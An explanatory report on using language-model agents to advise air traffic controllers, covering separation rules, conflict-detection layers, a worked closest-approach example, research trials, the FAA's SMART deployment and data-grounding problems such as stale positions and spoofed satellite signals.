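# Language models as decision support for air traffic controllers: what safety requires and what has been shown

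## How controllers keep aircraft apart

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a set distance apart and keeps traffic moving. Controllers watch aircraft on a surveillance display, work out which ones will come too close, and instruct pilots to climb, descend, turn or change speed. Software already helps controllers predict these conflicts. Researchers are now testing whether agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could also help them decide how to respond. Such an agent would be added to a decades-old system of rules, roles and warning devices.

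### Sectors and clearances

Control centres divide the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with defined sides, floor and ceiling. In busy airspace two people usually run each one. Before a flight reaches the sector, the planning controller works out at what level it will enter, where it will leave, and whether it will come too close to other aircraft on the way. The tactical controller (in much of Europe, the executive controller) talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft already in the sector apart. When traffic builds up, a centre can split a sector in two and open another pair of desks.

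A clearance is a controller's authorisation or instruction to a pilot, such as a new level or heading. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes the worldwide procedures in *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2016, with amendments up to November 2024). A controller must issue a clearance early enough for the aircraft to comply, and must never clear a manoeuvre that would bring two aircraft closer than the rules allow. A pilot can ask for a different clearance if the first is unsuitable. Over voice radio, the pilot repeats the safety-related parts, which always include any level, heading or speed. The controller listens to this readback and corrects any discrepancy at once. Even a small turn therefore takes two transmissions on a frequency that every aircraft in the sector shares.

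### How close is too close

The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules permit between two aircraft, and there is one for horizontal distance and one for vertical. Two aircraft must always meet at least one of these minima. For example, one airliner may cross directly above another with 1,000 ft between them, or the two may fly at the same level several miles apart. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft meet neither minimum.

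For controllers who work with radar, or with positions that aircraft broadcast themselves, ICAO sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles (NM), or 9.3 km. The responsible authority may lower it to 3 NM where the surveillance equipment is good enough, and to 2.5 NM between aircraft lined up on the same final approach. The vertical minimum is 1,000 ft below flight level 290 and 2,000 ft from there upwards. In designated airspace, which today includes most busy high-level airspace, 1,000 ft is enough up to flight level 410. (Flight levels give height in hundreds of feet against a standard air pressure, so flight level 290 is roughly 29,000 ft.)

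American practice is similar. *Section 5. Radar Separation*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) order for controllers, sets the en-route minimum at 5 miles below flight level 600 and 10 miles above it. The minimum falls to 3 miles in specially defined areas up to flight level 230. Around airports, it is usually 3 miles close to the radar antenna.

Some situations have their own separation minimums. A light aircraft following the largest type on approach needs 8 NM because of the larger aircraft's wake turbulence. ICAO's *Update on the amendment concerning separation minima based on an ATS surveillance* (2025) presents a new minimum of 15 NM over oceans and remote land areas for aircraft that controllers can follow by surveillance but cannot reach by ordinary voice radio. A program that checks separation must apply the correct minimum for each pair of aircraft at each place.

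Five miles is less room than it sounds. Two airliners meeting head-on at 480 knots (kt) each use it up in 19 seconds.

### Layers, from months to seconds

A conflict is a loss of separation that is predicted to happen if nobody acts. Several layers of people and software look for conflicts or try to prevent them, and each has its own look-ahead time, which is how far ahead it predicts the traffic.

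| Layer | Look-ahead time | Who acts | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow management | months to hours | flow managers | compares expected traffic with sector capacity |
| Medium-term conflict detection | up to about 20 minutes | mainly the planning controller | predicts trajectories and compares them in pairs |
| The controller's own separation work | minutes | tactical controller | displays traffic and tests the controller's ideas |
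| Short-term conflict alert | up to 2 minutes | tactical controller | projects surveillance tracks forward |
| Airborne collision avoidance | less than a minute | pilots | tracks nearby aircraft and commands a climb or descent |

Flow management keeps the number of conflicts in a sector within what its controllers can handle, but it does not separate particular pairs of aircraft. The authority declares how many flights each sector can accept in a given period, and when demand is likely to exceed that number, flow managers reroute or reschedule flights. ICAO divides the work into a strategic phase, typically two to six months ahead, a pre-tactical phase on the day before, and a tactical phase on the day itself.

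Medium-term conflict detection is the first layer that checks aircraft in pairs. According to AIN's *Eurocontrol upbeat over conflict-resolution tool* (2007), it calculates each aircraft's trajectory from the flight plan, the performance of the aircraft type and the weather, then refines the result using the aircraft's actual flight. A buffer zone surrounds each trajectory. Eurocontrol (2002), the European air navigation agency, presented a design in which a clock signal triggers the check every five seconds, and the detection program adds, updates or removes conflicts on the controller's screen. The calculation includes new clearances only if the controller has entered them.

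In the typical procedure described in Imibo's *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD)*, the planning controller receives the notice, assesses it, and decides whether to act or keep watching. A "what-if" function lets the controller try out a change before issuing it. *Medium Term Conflict Detection (MTCD) and conformance monitor tools*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, describes planned simulations of a companion function called "what else". A "what else" display is usually meant to show which other levels or headings are free before the controller picks one.

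This layer has been in daily use for years. NATS, the British air traffic company, introduced such a tool at its Swanwick centre in 2011, with trajectories predicted up to 18 minutes ahead. Eurocontrol had earlier run live trials at Maastricht, Malmö and Rome, and FlightGlobal reported that the agency concluded the alerts helped controllers plan. Eurocontrol was judging a tool it had developed itself, though it based its conclusion on real traffic.

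The tactical controller's work is the middle layer and the least automated. Tools detect conflicts and test proposed solutions, but the controller chooses the change of heading, level or speed that removes the conflict. Pham, Ali and colleagues call conflict resolution "a typical human-centric and safety-critical task" in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*. An assistant that proposes resolutions would work in this layer, or just before it at the planner's desk.

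The last two layers are safety nets, automatic last warnings that work independently of the planning tools. Short-term conflict alert, which runs on the ground, uses surveillance data to project each aircraft's current position and height forward. It sets off a sound or a visual signal if the distance between two aircraft will fall below a set threshold within a set time, and the controller must then assess the situation immediately. Ground-based nets of this type give up to two minutes' warning, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking. Designers have to make them sensitive enough to warn of real conflicts in time, but not so sensitive that controllers learn to discount them because of false alerts.

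When an aircraft is climbing and will level off 1,000 ft below another, a straight projection of its climb passes through the aircraft above, so the alert sounds even though both pilots are doing what they should. One remedy is to use data that the aircraft transmits, such as the level its crew has selected on the autopilot or its bank angle. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced short-term conflict alert (STCA) with down-linked parameters* describes how engineers tried this in Milan to make alerts more accurate and reduce nuisance alerts.

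Airborne collision avoidance (TCAS, or more generally ACAS) works without anyone on the ground. Equipment on board interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, estimates how soon the aircraft will meet, and, in roughly the last half-minute, issues a command to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Older versions follow hand-written rules, while the newer ACAS X looks up its command in a table that engineers computed in advance from a probabilistic model of encounters.

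Once a pilot reports such a command, ICAO forbids the controller to interfere with the flight path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. During the manoeuvre, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others the manoeuvre affects. In normal work, controllers must separate aircraft that carry the equipment exactly as they separate aircraft that do not. By the same logic, nobody should excuse a new advisory tool's errors on the ground that a safety net will catch them.

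All of these programs work with geometry, aircraft performance figures, thresholds and tables. None of them needs a language model.

### The closest point of approach

The basic calculation in conflict detection gives the closest point of approach, meaning when two aircraft will be nearest each other on their present courses and how far apart they will be then.

Let r be the position of aircraft B as seen from aircraft A, and v the velocity of B relative to A. If neither turns nor changes speed, the relative position after a time t is r + vt. The square of the distance between them is then

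|r + vt|² = |r|² + 2(r·v)t + |v|²t²

where r·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching components. This is a parabola in t that opens upwards, so it has a single lowest point, where its slope 2(r·v) + 2|v|²t equals zero. Solving for t gives

t* = −(r·v)/|v|²

A negative t* means the aircraft have already passed their nearest point and are moving apart. If v is zero, they fly in formation and the distance between them never changes.

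For example, suppose aircraft A flies east at 480 kt, or 8 NM a minute. Aircraft B, at the same level, is 40 NM east and 46 NM south of A and flies north at the same speed. With east as the first component and north as the second, r = (40, −46) and v = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8). Then r·v = −320 − 368 = −688 and |v|² = 128, so t* = 688/128, or about 5.4 minutes. By then each aircraft has flown 43 NM. A is 3 NM past B's path, B is 3 NM short of A's path, and they are √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 NM, apart.

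That is below 5 NM, so the pair is in conflict. The squared distance between the aircraft is 18 + 128(t − t*)², where t* is the time of closest approach. It equals 25, the square of the minimum, about 0.23 minutes before and after t*. The aircraft therefore lose separation after about 5.1 minutes and regain it about 28 seconds later. The same encounter would be legal in airspace with a 3 NM minimum.

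The answer depends heavily on its inputs. If B flew at 468 kt instead of 480, perhaps because of a slightly stronger headwind, the two aircraft would pass just over 5 NM apart and there would be no conflict. A 12 kt error in speed shifts the predicted position by 0.4 NM over two minutes but by 4 NM over twenty, which is nearly the whole minimum. The positions on the display are also some seconds old. Medium-term tools therefore need buffers, and some of the conflicts they report would never have happened. A shorter look-ahead time makes the prediction more certain but leaves less time to act on it.

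### Two ways out

If both aircraft are at flight level 350, in airspace where 1,000 ft of vertical separation is enough, the controller can clear B to climb to flight level 360. B must reach that level before horizontal separation falls below the minimum. At 1,000 ft a minute the climb takes one minute, so B must start climbing within 4.1 minutes. At 500 ft a minute, it must start within 3.1 minutes. In airspace that requires 2,000 ft, the climb takes twice as long.

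The level change makes B burn some extra fuel, because crews plan for the level that suits the aircraft's weight, and a heavy aircraft may be unable to climb. Flight level 360 also has to be free. Cruising levels normally alternate by direction, so a climb of 1,000 ft puts B at a level used by westbound aircraft. A controller may clear a flight to such a level, but has to check for new conflicts there and will probably want to move the flight off it later.

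The other way is to turn one of the aircraft. If B turns 10 degrees left at once, onto heading 350, it aims further behind A, and the formula with the new velocity gives a closest distance of 9.5 NM. Delay quickly reduces this distance. The same turn gives 7.6 NM if made after two minutes and 5.6 NM after four, treating the turn as instantaneous. The direction of the turn matters even more than its timing. If B turns 10 degrees right, onto heading 010, it points almost at where A will be, and the two pass 1.1 NM apart, far closer than if the controller had done nothing.

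The left turn adds little distance. If B holds the new heading until the aircraft are closest and then returns to its route at the same angle, it flies about 1.2 NM further, which takes about nine seconds. It also strays almost 7 NM to the west, and that space must be clear too. ICAO rules out vectoring an aircraft to within 2.5 NM of the edge of the controller's own airspace unless local arrangements protect the traffic on the other side. The greater burden is on the attention of the controller, who has to watch the turn take effect, decide when it is no longer needed, and then call the pilot again with an instruction to resume normal navigation.

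Slowing B by 20 kt would in principle also work, leaving 5.5 NM between the aircraft at the closest point. But the margin is small, and a heavily loaded aircraft at high altitude may not be able to slow down much.

If nobody acted, a short-term conflict alert set to give a full two minutes' warning would sound about 3.1 minutes into the encounter. If the call, the readback and the start of the turn then took half a minute, a ten-degree left turn would still keep the aircraft 5.9 NM apart. The airborne collision avoidance system would most likely issue no command, because it is designed only to prevent collisions. Aircraft that pass 4.2 NM apart have broken the separation minimum but are not about to collide.

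### What a language model agent adds

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It uses its entire input to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. This loop does not look up aircraft positions or solve for t*, but engineers can supply both through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to other software. For example, the model might output a request for the closest point of approach of two named flights. The surrounding software recognises the request, runs the calculation, and adds the result to the model's input. A model that makes several such requests, each based on earlier results, is an agent. In the crossing example, it could fetch the traffic, call a conflict check, and test heading 350 for aircraft B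 before writing its advice.

The same question can still bring different answers, because the software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the weights by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one. If a model gives 60 per cent to "climb" and 40 per cent to "turn", the software picks the turn four times in ten at temperature 1. At 0.8 the turn's share drops to 38 per cent, and it approaches zero as the temperature does. Even then, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely. Some of this variety is harmless, since a climb and a left turn both resolve the crossing. But a change of only a few characters can also turn "heading 350" into "heading 010", which is a different instruction.

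Researchers who test these systems repeat their runs. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller against the transcript of a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. They set the temperature to 0.8 and ran every condition three times with different random seeds, for a total of 540 conversations.

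Their test also shows that a model's answers vary with the text that comes before the question. At one point, the real controller ended radar service and handed the pilot over to Hayward. A model whose input contained its own earlier replies answered the pilot's call with "Roger" and left out the handover. When the researchers replaced those replies with what the real controller had said, the model answered the same call with the right facility and radio frequency.

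## Why air traffic control is used as a test, and where AI advice is in use

In air traffic control, researchers have unusually many ways to check a language model's answer. Ghazanfari and colleagues could tell that "Roger" was the wrong reply because they had a transcript of what the real controller said. If a model recommends heading 010 for aircraft B in the crossing example, a few lines of arithmetic show that the advice is wrong.

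Air traffic control is used as a test mainly because of this numerical definition of failure. A program can run thousands of encounters overnight and count the losses of separation without anyone reading the model's answers. Controllers also use standard phrases, and most clearances consist of a call sign, an instruction and a number, so software can pick "heading 350" out of a sentence and act on it. Recorded traffic is easy to find. *AAM-Gym* (2022), which describes a test bed for air taxis and similar aircraft, recommends the OpenSky Network, a free source of the signals that aircraft transmit. Control centres also record their radio traffic, and researchers have obtained some of those recordings. A licensed controller can judge whether a piece of advice was sensible when this can't be calculated.

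Researchers can also test advice in simulation, without real aircraft. Jacco Hoekstra and Joost Ellerbroek presented BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator, in 2016. The user writes a text file that lists the aircraft, their routes and their departure times. At each time step, BlueSky supplies the state of every aircraft and accepts new commands. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (2025), a study of air-taxi noise over South Austin, a learning program read the aircraft states from BlueSky, sent back altitude changes, and improved over many runs of the same scenario. *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* (2023) notes that BlueSky can also simulate large numbers of aircraft in fast time. Neither study was about language models, but BlueSky's text interface suits them well, and researchers have connected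 language-model agents to it to resolve conflicts.

### What the test leaves out

A simulated aircraft carries out every command unless the researcher programs it to do otherwise. A real pilot may be talking to someone else, mishear the heading, or refuse it because of a storm. In the crossing example, delay makes the left turn less effective, but a simulator with perfect pilots shows the result of an immediate turn. Researchers can program delays and refusals, but they have to guess how often these happen.

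Transcripts leave out the sound of the voice. Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller, told CNN that stress in a pilot's voice is a key signal that something is wrong (Eadicicco, 2025, *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?*).

Disasters are too rare to show up in an ordinary test. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 encounters. A trial of 1,000 encounters would have a 99 per cent chance of producing no dangerous answers. The FAA handles more than 44,000 flights a day, according to Eadicicco, so if each flight needed one piece of advice, the model would give a dangerous answer about every two days. Researchers can fill a simulation with difficult encounters, but the failure rate they measure then doesn't apply to normal traffic.

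Recorded data shows only what human controllers chose to do. If the controller climbed B to flight level 360, the recording doesn't show how the left turn would have gone. A scoring program that rewards agreement with the recording would mark the left turn as wrong, although it resolves the conflict just as well. Many conflicts never appear in the data because a controller removed them early. To recreate one, a researcher has to delete the controller's instruction and estimate where the aircraft would have flown. Transcripts have a similar limit, because the pilot's next recorded line replies to the real controller even when the model's output was different.

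### Letting language models write the scenarios

Training departments also need more hard cases, but designing them by hand is slow. In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, used language models to generate them.

Gould and colleagues first convert the sector into a graph of its geometry, its routes and the named points along them, because a model cannot read a sector map as a controller does. The prompt then specifies whether aircraft should interact, and if so, how and where. A designer could use a method like this to generate traffic similar to the crossing example at a particular point. If the result is flawed, the designer can describe the problem in plain words and the model generates a new version, although the team calls its findings on this step initial.

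In one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, GPT-5 and the open-weight GPT-oss-120b could all produce heavy-traffic scenarios that were operationally realistic. Errors matter less in writing scenarios than in solving them, because an instructor can discard a bad scenario before any trainee sees it, and an ordinary conflict check can confirm that the scenario contains the requested conflict. Generated scenarios make up for the shortage of hard cases, but they do not show how often such cases occur in real traffic.

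### Hours to decide, or minutes

Strategic advice concerns the flow of traffic hours or days ahead, such as how many arrivals an airport can take or which flights should avoid a storm. It goes to traffic managers, who can compare it with the forecast, ask a colleague, and change the plan later. Bad advice at this stage usually causes delays and wastes fuel. It can also send too many flights into one sector and give its controller more conflicts to handle at once. The controller, the conflict tools and the safety nets are still in place if that happens.

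Tactical advice concerns particular aircraft in the next few minutes, and the radio call and the turn use up part of that time. If the controller accepts a wrong heading, little can catch the error except the controller's own monitoring and the safety nets.

### ChatATC

The best-documented language model on the strategic side deals with ground delay programmes. When fog or wind reduces the number of aircraft an airport can land, American traffic managers lower its arrival rate and hold flights at their departure airports so that they don't have to wait in the air. Managers have asked why each programme feels like starting from scratch, Max Li of the University of Michigan told *Aerospace America*.

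In *CHATATC*, Abdulhak, Li and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that answers questions about past programmes. They collected 86,842 records of new, revised and cancelled programmes at 146 airports from February 2000 to November 2023. The team included Wayne Hubbard, a traffic management officer at the FAA.

The archive was far too long to fit into a model's input, so in a first trial the team pasted in only the 13 longest records. GPT-4 correctly extracted the arrival rates, delays and cause of a programme at Newark. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4, training it further on new examples, to make separate versions for San Francisco and Newark. Each version learned from only 500 of the archive's more than 80,000 records, again the longest ones.

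The San Francisco version could find a programme by date, cause or arrival rate, but it did badly when the answer depended on comparing records. When the researchers asked which programme had the highest maximum delay, it named one from February 2009 with 784 minutes. A manual search found delays of 1,444 minutes. The longer delay may not have been among the 500 records, but the answer didn't warn the user of that. A simple database query would have sorted the whole archive correctly.

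To tidy up the output, the team instructed ChatATC to list the date, times, arrival rate, runway configuration and cause of each programme. The answers became more consistent, but ChatATC could no longer retrieve exact dates, even though the records contain them. The team found no significant difference in accuracy between temperature settings of 0.2 and 1.2.

Abdulhak and colleagues give examples but no overall error rate, and they leave a baseline for judging such models to future work. They limit ChatATC to uses that are not critical to safety, and they tell users on its draft home page that ChatATC does not make predictions.

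The group has since built a phone app for ChatATC and started on a second tool, which writes training scenarios for traffic managers. Statistical models based on past weather and delays generate realistic figures, and a language model turns them into a script. Li estimates that a person needs 15 to 20 hours to write such a script. Button asked Michael McCormick, a former vice president in the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, to review the work. McCormick thought the training tool was viable but saw less promise in ChatATC, because he considers ground delay programmes already fairly easy to write.

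Li hopes that ChatATC will eventually suggest three or four ideas at a time, of which perhaps two would be useless. A traffic manager planning the afternoon can sort through such a list, but a tactical controller with five minutes left to act probably can't.

### SMART

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using a much larger strategic system, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART), at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and departure times. Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already made software for airline dispatchers, is building it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

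The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the system a planning layer and says controllers remain responsible for separation. It also says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts before they occur". The FAA appears to mean clashes between airlines' plans and its own, which may come to light only when a flight is at the gate or already in the air. It does not claim that SMART predicts losses of separation.

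According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the AI's output and forward suggestions to the national command centre in Virginia, which sends them to individual facilities. Managers there decide whether to use them.

The fact sheet does not mention language models. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes the technology as predictive AI, and Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, says it is not generative AI, the category that includes language models.

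Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, also says that SMART does not automate air traffic control. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he describes a tool for traffic managers, who can accept or reject its proposals, and says, "The machine never makes a decision." The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, took no position on SMART's merits. In Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the union said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the system and so could not speak to the effect on controllers.

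On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, the Democratic representative whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. He said he had learned that nobody had consulted controllers about the design or trained them to use it (Common Dreams, *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*). By 2 October, a talk with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, he helped lead a letter asking the FAA to pause the system. He said in an accompanying statement that he wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified tests before deployment (FedScoop, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*).

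On 13 October, twenty-three House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that they feared SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". They also asked whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety and reliability.

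The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. By the FAA's count, the system had helped reroute 180 flights, between three and four a day, and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. These figures measure efficiency, not how often SMART's advice was wrong or how often local managers rejected it.

Three days after the expansion, a nationwide ground stop halted departures for nearly five hours. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. KIOS's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bedford later traced the failure to a contractor's work on a communications router in Arkansas.

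Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and kept it separate from the systems controllers use. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that when Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show the tool was ready to expand, Bedford mentioned a safety officer assigned to the project but named no benchmark. Without a published benchmark, outsiders have no agreed standard for judging whether the tool is ready to expand.

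### Separation in live operations

The FAA's description of SMART and American news coverage up to 1 December 2026 report no language model advising controllers on the separation of live traffic. This evidence comes almost entirely from one country and one programme, so it does not show whether a provider elsewhere has put such a model into service.

At least one company, NoamAI, is trying to sell AI advice for the control tower. At the Airspace World 2025 trade event, it presented an assistant that monitors aircraft positions and live radio communications and predicts conflicts. Airport Technology's *NoamAI unveils AI system to assist air traffic controllers* describes the assistant's methods as machine learning and predictive modelling and does not mention a language model. At the time, the company was looking for regulators to work with on certification before deployment. Sagun expects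 certification to be difficult for any such product because AI changes so quickly.

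## Giving the model the live traffic picture

A language model receives all its information about the traffic as text, either in the prompt or as the result of a tool call. Other software has to write that text, which must describe the live state of the sector: the aircraft's current positions, speeds, levels and flight plans, the clearances already issued, the weather and any airspace restrictions. Engineers use the term "grounding" for tying a model's output to the live state and to current rules, so that it does not rely on what the model learned in training.

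Each of these facts passes through several systems on its way to the model, and each system can delay, drop or distort it. The model's answer will read just as fluently if the data is wrong.

### Surveillance

Most position data depends on equipment aboard the aircraft. A ground station interrogates the aircraft's transponder, which replies with an identity and a pressure altitude, and the station works out the position from the direction and timing of the reply. Many aircraft also broadcast positions calculated from satellite signals, a method called ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast). A tracking program then merges the reports into one track per aircraft.

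*EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance* (Alford) sets out what Eurocontrol requires of surveillance systems where the minimum separation between aircraft is 5 NM. Engineers check how reliably a new position arrives within a fixed interval, which may be no longer than 8 seconds, though Eurocontrol recommends 6. Every position must come with the time at which it applied. The system must also mark a track as "coasted" if no new report has arrived and the tracker has extended the old course. Control centres don't have to display that mark, so a developer who copies only what the controller sees may pass an estimated position to the model as a measured one.

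Aircraft can also be missing from the data. Eurocontrol's requirements cover long gaps in the reports, as well as false tracks that appear close to real ones. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, "Radar data not displayed" was one of 23 safety issues raised by American controllers that led to alert bulletins in 2011. The software that prepares the text can also omit aircraft. If it lists only those inside the sector, it may leave out aircraft B of the crossing example, which is still 46 NM to the south. A controller who spoke to B's previous sector a minute ago might notice the omission, but a model cannot detect from a list of aircraft that one is missing.

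Numbers can lose their units when one program passes them to another. Aircraft A and B will pass 4.2 NM apart, which is 7.9 km. If a tool returns only "7.9" and the model reads it as nautical miles, the model will miss the conflict.

Two speeds in the same unit can also measure different things. *ASTRA* (2026), which describes a simulator for training controllers, lists the values its simulator computes at each simulated radar sweep: latitude, longitude, altitude, heading, indicated airspeed, vertical speed and bank angle. Indicated airspeed is the reading on the pilot's instrument, and in the thin air at flight level 350 it is only about 285 kt for an airliner flying at 480 kt over the ground in still air. If an agent used 285 kt as the ground speed of both aircraft, it would still get a miss distance of 4.2 NM, but it would expect the closest approach in nine minutes instead of 5.4.

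### False satellite positions

The reliability of an ADS-B position depends on the satellite signals the aircraft receives. These signals are weaker than the background noise by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter can easily drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to produce a false position (spoofing). *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) notes from Eurocontrol's records that the share of flights reporting such interference has risen rapidly since 2022. The affected areas have spread from north-eastern Europe to the Mediterranean, and interference also occurs around Myanmar, the South China Sea and the border between India and Pakistan.

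Jamming usually leaves a visible gap or a warning, but spoofing may leave neither. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, and *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) explains that the receiver then calculates a wrong position without detecting anything unusual in the signal. In the crossing example, an error of only 1.1 NM to the south in B's reported position would hide the conflict.

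Ground software can look for physically implausible positions. The method in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) searches for abrupt jumps in the positions that aircraft report. A false position that drifts slowly from the true one would be harder to find this way. Radar offers an independent check because it measures the aircraft's position from the ground. But the software can compare radar positions with reported ones only if it keeps them separate and records the source of each.

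### Flight plans, clearances, weather and airspace

Surveillance gives an aircraft's position, but its future path depends on the flight plan and on any clearances the controller has issued since. A busy controller may speak a clearance first and type it later, so the newest one can be missing from the data. Suppose aircraft A and B are in conflict at flight level 350, and the controller has just cleared A by radio to climb to 360 but hasn't entered the clearance yet. In the data, both aircraft are still staying at 350, so an agent might recommend climbing B to 360, which would put them back in conflict 1,000 ft higher.

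A simulator like ASTRA avoids this problem because it stores each aircraft's target altitude, heading and speed along with the actual values. A live system has to assemble this information from the controller's entries and any selected levels the aircraft transmit. Speech recognition could fill in some of the missing clearances, though it makes mistakes.

The software also has to match each clearance to the right aircraft. Ghazanfari's team told its models to shorten the call sign Cessna 715 Mike Tango to "5 Mike Tango" in every transmission, including the first. That works with one aircraft on the frequency. If 425 Mike Tango were also there, both call signs would shorten to "5 Mike Tango", and a program that matched text by call sign could give one aircraft the other's level. Matching by the unique address in the transponder's reply avoids this for surveillance data, but spoken clearances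 don't contain that address.

Weather data also goes out of date. A storm that moves east at 30 kt travels 5 NM in ten minutes. The left turn in the crossing example takes B almost 7 NM to the west. If a ten-minute-old weather image shows such a storm 10 NM west of B's route, the turn looks clear, although the storm is now only 5 NM from the route.

Airspace restrictions pose a different problem, because a missing notice looks the same as an open area. In the second flight that Ghazanfari's team transcribed, a pilot asked to cross the airspace over San Francisco, and the controller replied that the tower wasn't accepting such flights at that moment, which a chart would not have shown. The feed must therefore mark open areas as open, with a time, and the software should treat an area with no entry as "unknown".

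These feeds are not synchronized. *AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single model that would take in radio calls, tracks, weather and notices together, align them in time, and give each a confidence based on signal quality and missing data. The paper identifies the problem but reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence that this solution works.

### When one position is older than the other

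In the crossing example, B flies north at 8 NM a minute, so it covers 2 NM in 15 seconds. If B's position in the data is 15 seconds old, B appears 40 NM east and 48 NM south of A, instead of 46 NM south. Using r = (40, −48) and the same relative velocity v = (−8, 8), the formula puts the closest approach at t* = 704/128 = 5.5 minutes. The relative position is then (−4, −4), which gives a miss distance of √32, or 5.7 NM. The aircraft will actually pass 4.2 NM apart, so the prediction misses the conflict.

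| Age of A's position | Age of B's position | Predicted miss distance | Predicted time to closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| current | current | 4.2 NM | 5.4 min |
| current | 15 s | 5.7 NM | 5.5 min |
| 15 s | current | 2.8 NM | 5.5 min |
| 15 s | 15 s | 4.2 NM | 5.6 min |

Each extra second of age in B's position adds just under 0.1 NM to the predicted distance. A difference of 8 seconds, the longest interval that Eurocontrol allows, brings the predicted distance to almost exactly 5 NM. For this reason, Eurocontrol also limits how far apart in time the positions of two nearby aircraft may be.

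If both positions are equally old, the errors cancel and the calculated miss distance is correct. The only error is in the time remaining, which the agent overestimates by 15 seconds. As a result, the ten-degree left turn produces about a quarter of a mile less separation than predicted, which matters little at the start of this encounter and more near the end.

Adding velocity times age to each position corrects this by projecting them all forward to the same moment. For B this gives (40, −48) + 0.25 × (0, 8) = (40, −46), which is its true position. The projection is exact only while the aircraft holds its course. If an airliner has been turning at one degree a second for 15 seconds, its projected position is only about a quarter of a mile off, but the heading used for the projection is 15 degrees off. If the airliner then flies straight for five minutes, its predicted position will be about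 10 NM off.

A slow model can cause the same error as slow surveillance. Suppose an agent requests B's position, spends 15 seconds on other steps, then requests A's position and compares the two. Both positions were correct when they arrived, but B's is now 15 seconds old, so the comparison gives a separation of 5.7 NM. In tests by Ghazanfari and colleagues, the median time for one short reply ranged from 0.26 seconds for the fastest model to 1.74 seconds for the slowest. Eight consecutive steps of that length would take the slowest model about 14 seconds, and longer reasoning would take more.

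### A snapshot or a tool call

The simplest way to give a model the traffic picture is to put a snapshot of the whole sector in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) does this for small drones in the BlueSky simulator. At each time step, a program turns the state of every drone under the model's control into a structured prompt, the model returns an action, and the simulator then moves the traffic forward. Because the simulator waits for the model, the snapshot cannot go out of date. Real aircraft keep flying while the model computes, so good results in this kind of simulation do not show the effect of delay.

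With tool calls, the agent can request new data whenever it needs it. But each result becomes part of the model's input, as *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes, and stays there. Three minutes later, the input still contains an aircraft's old position, perhaps alongside a newer one, and the model has to select which to use. The order of the text is a poor guide because whether a radar track is still current depends on "trusted elapsed time", as *ChronoState* (2026) points out.

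Models have been poor at judging when to fetch new data. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked a follow-up question. The topics ranged from published regulations, which hardly change, to stock prices. The researchers set each follow-up question at three delays, and people judged whether the agent should look again or answer from what it had. The researchers then removed the cases on which people were unsure, leaving 3,016.

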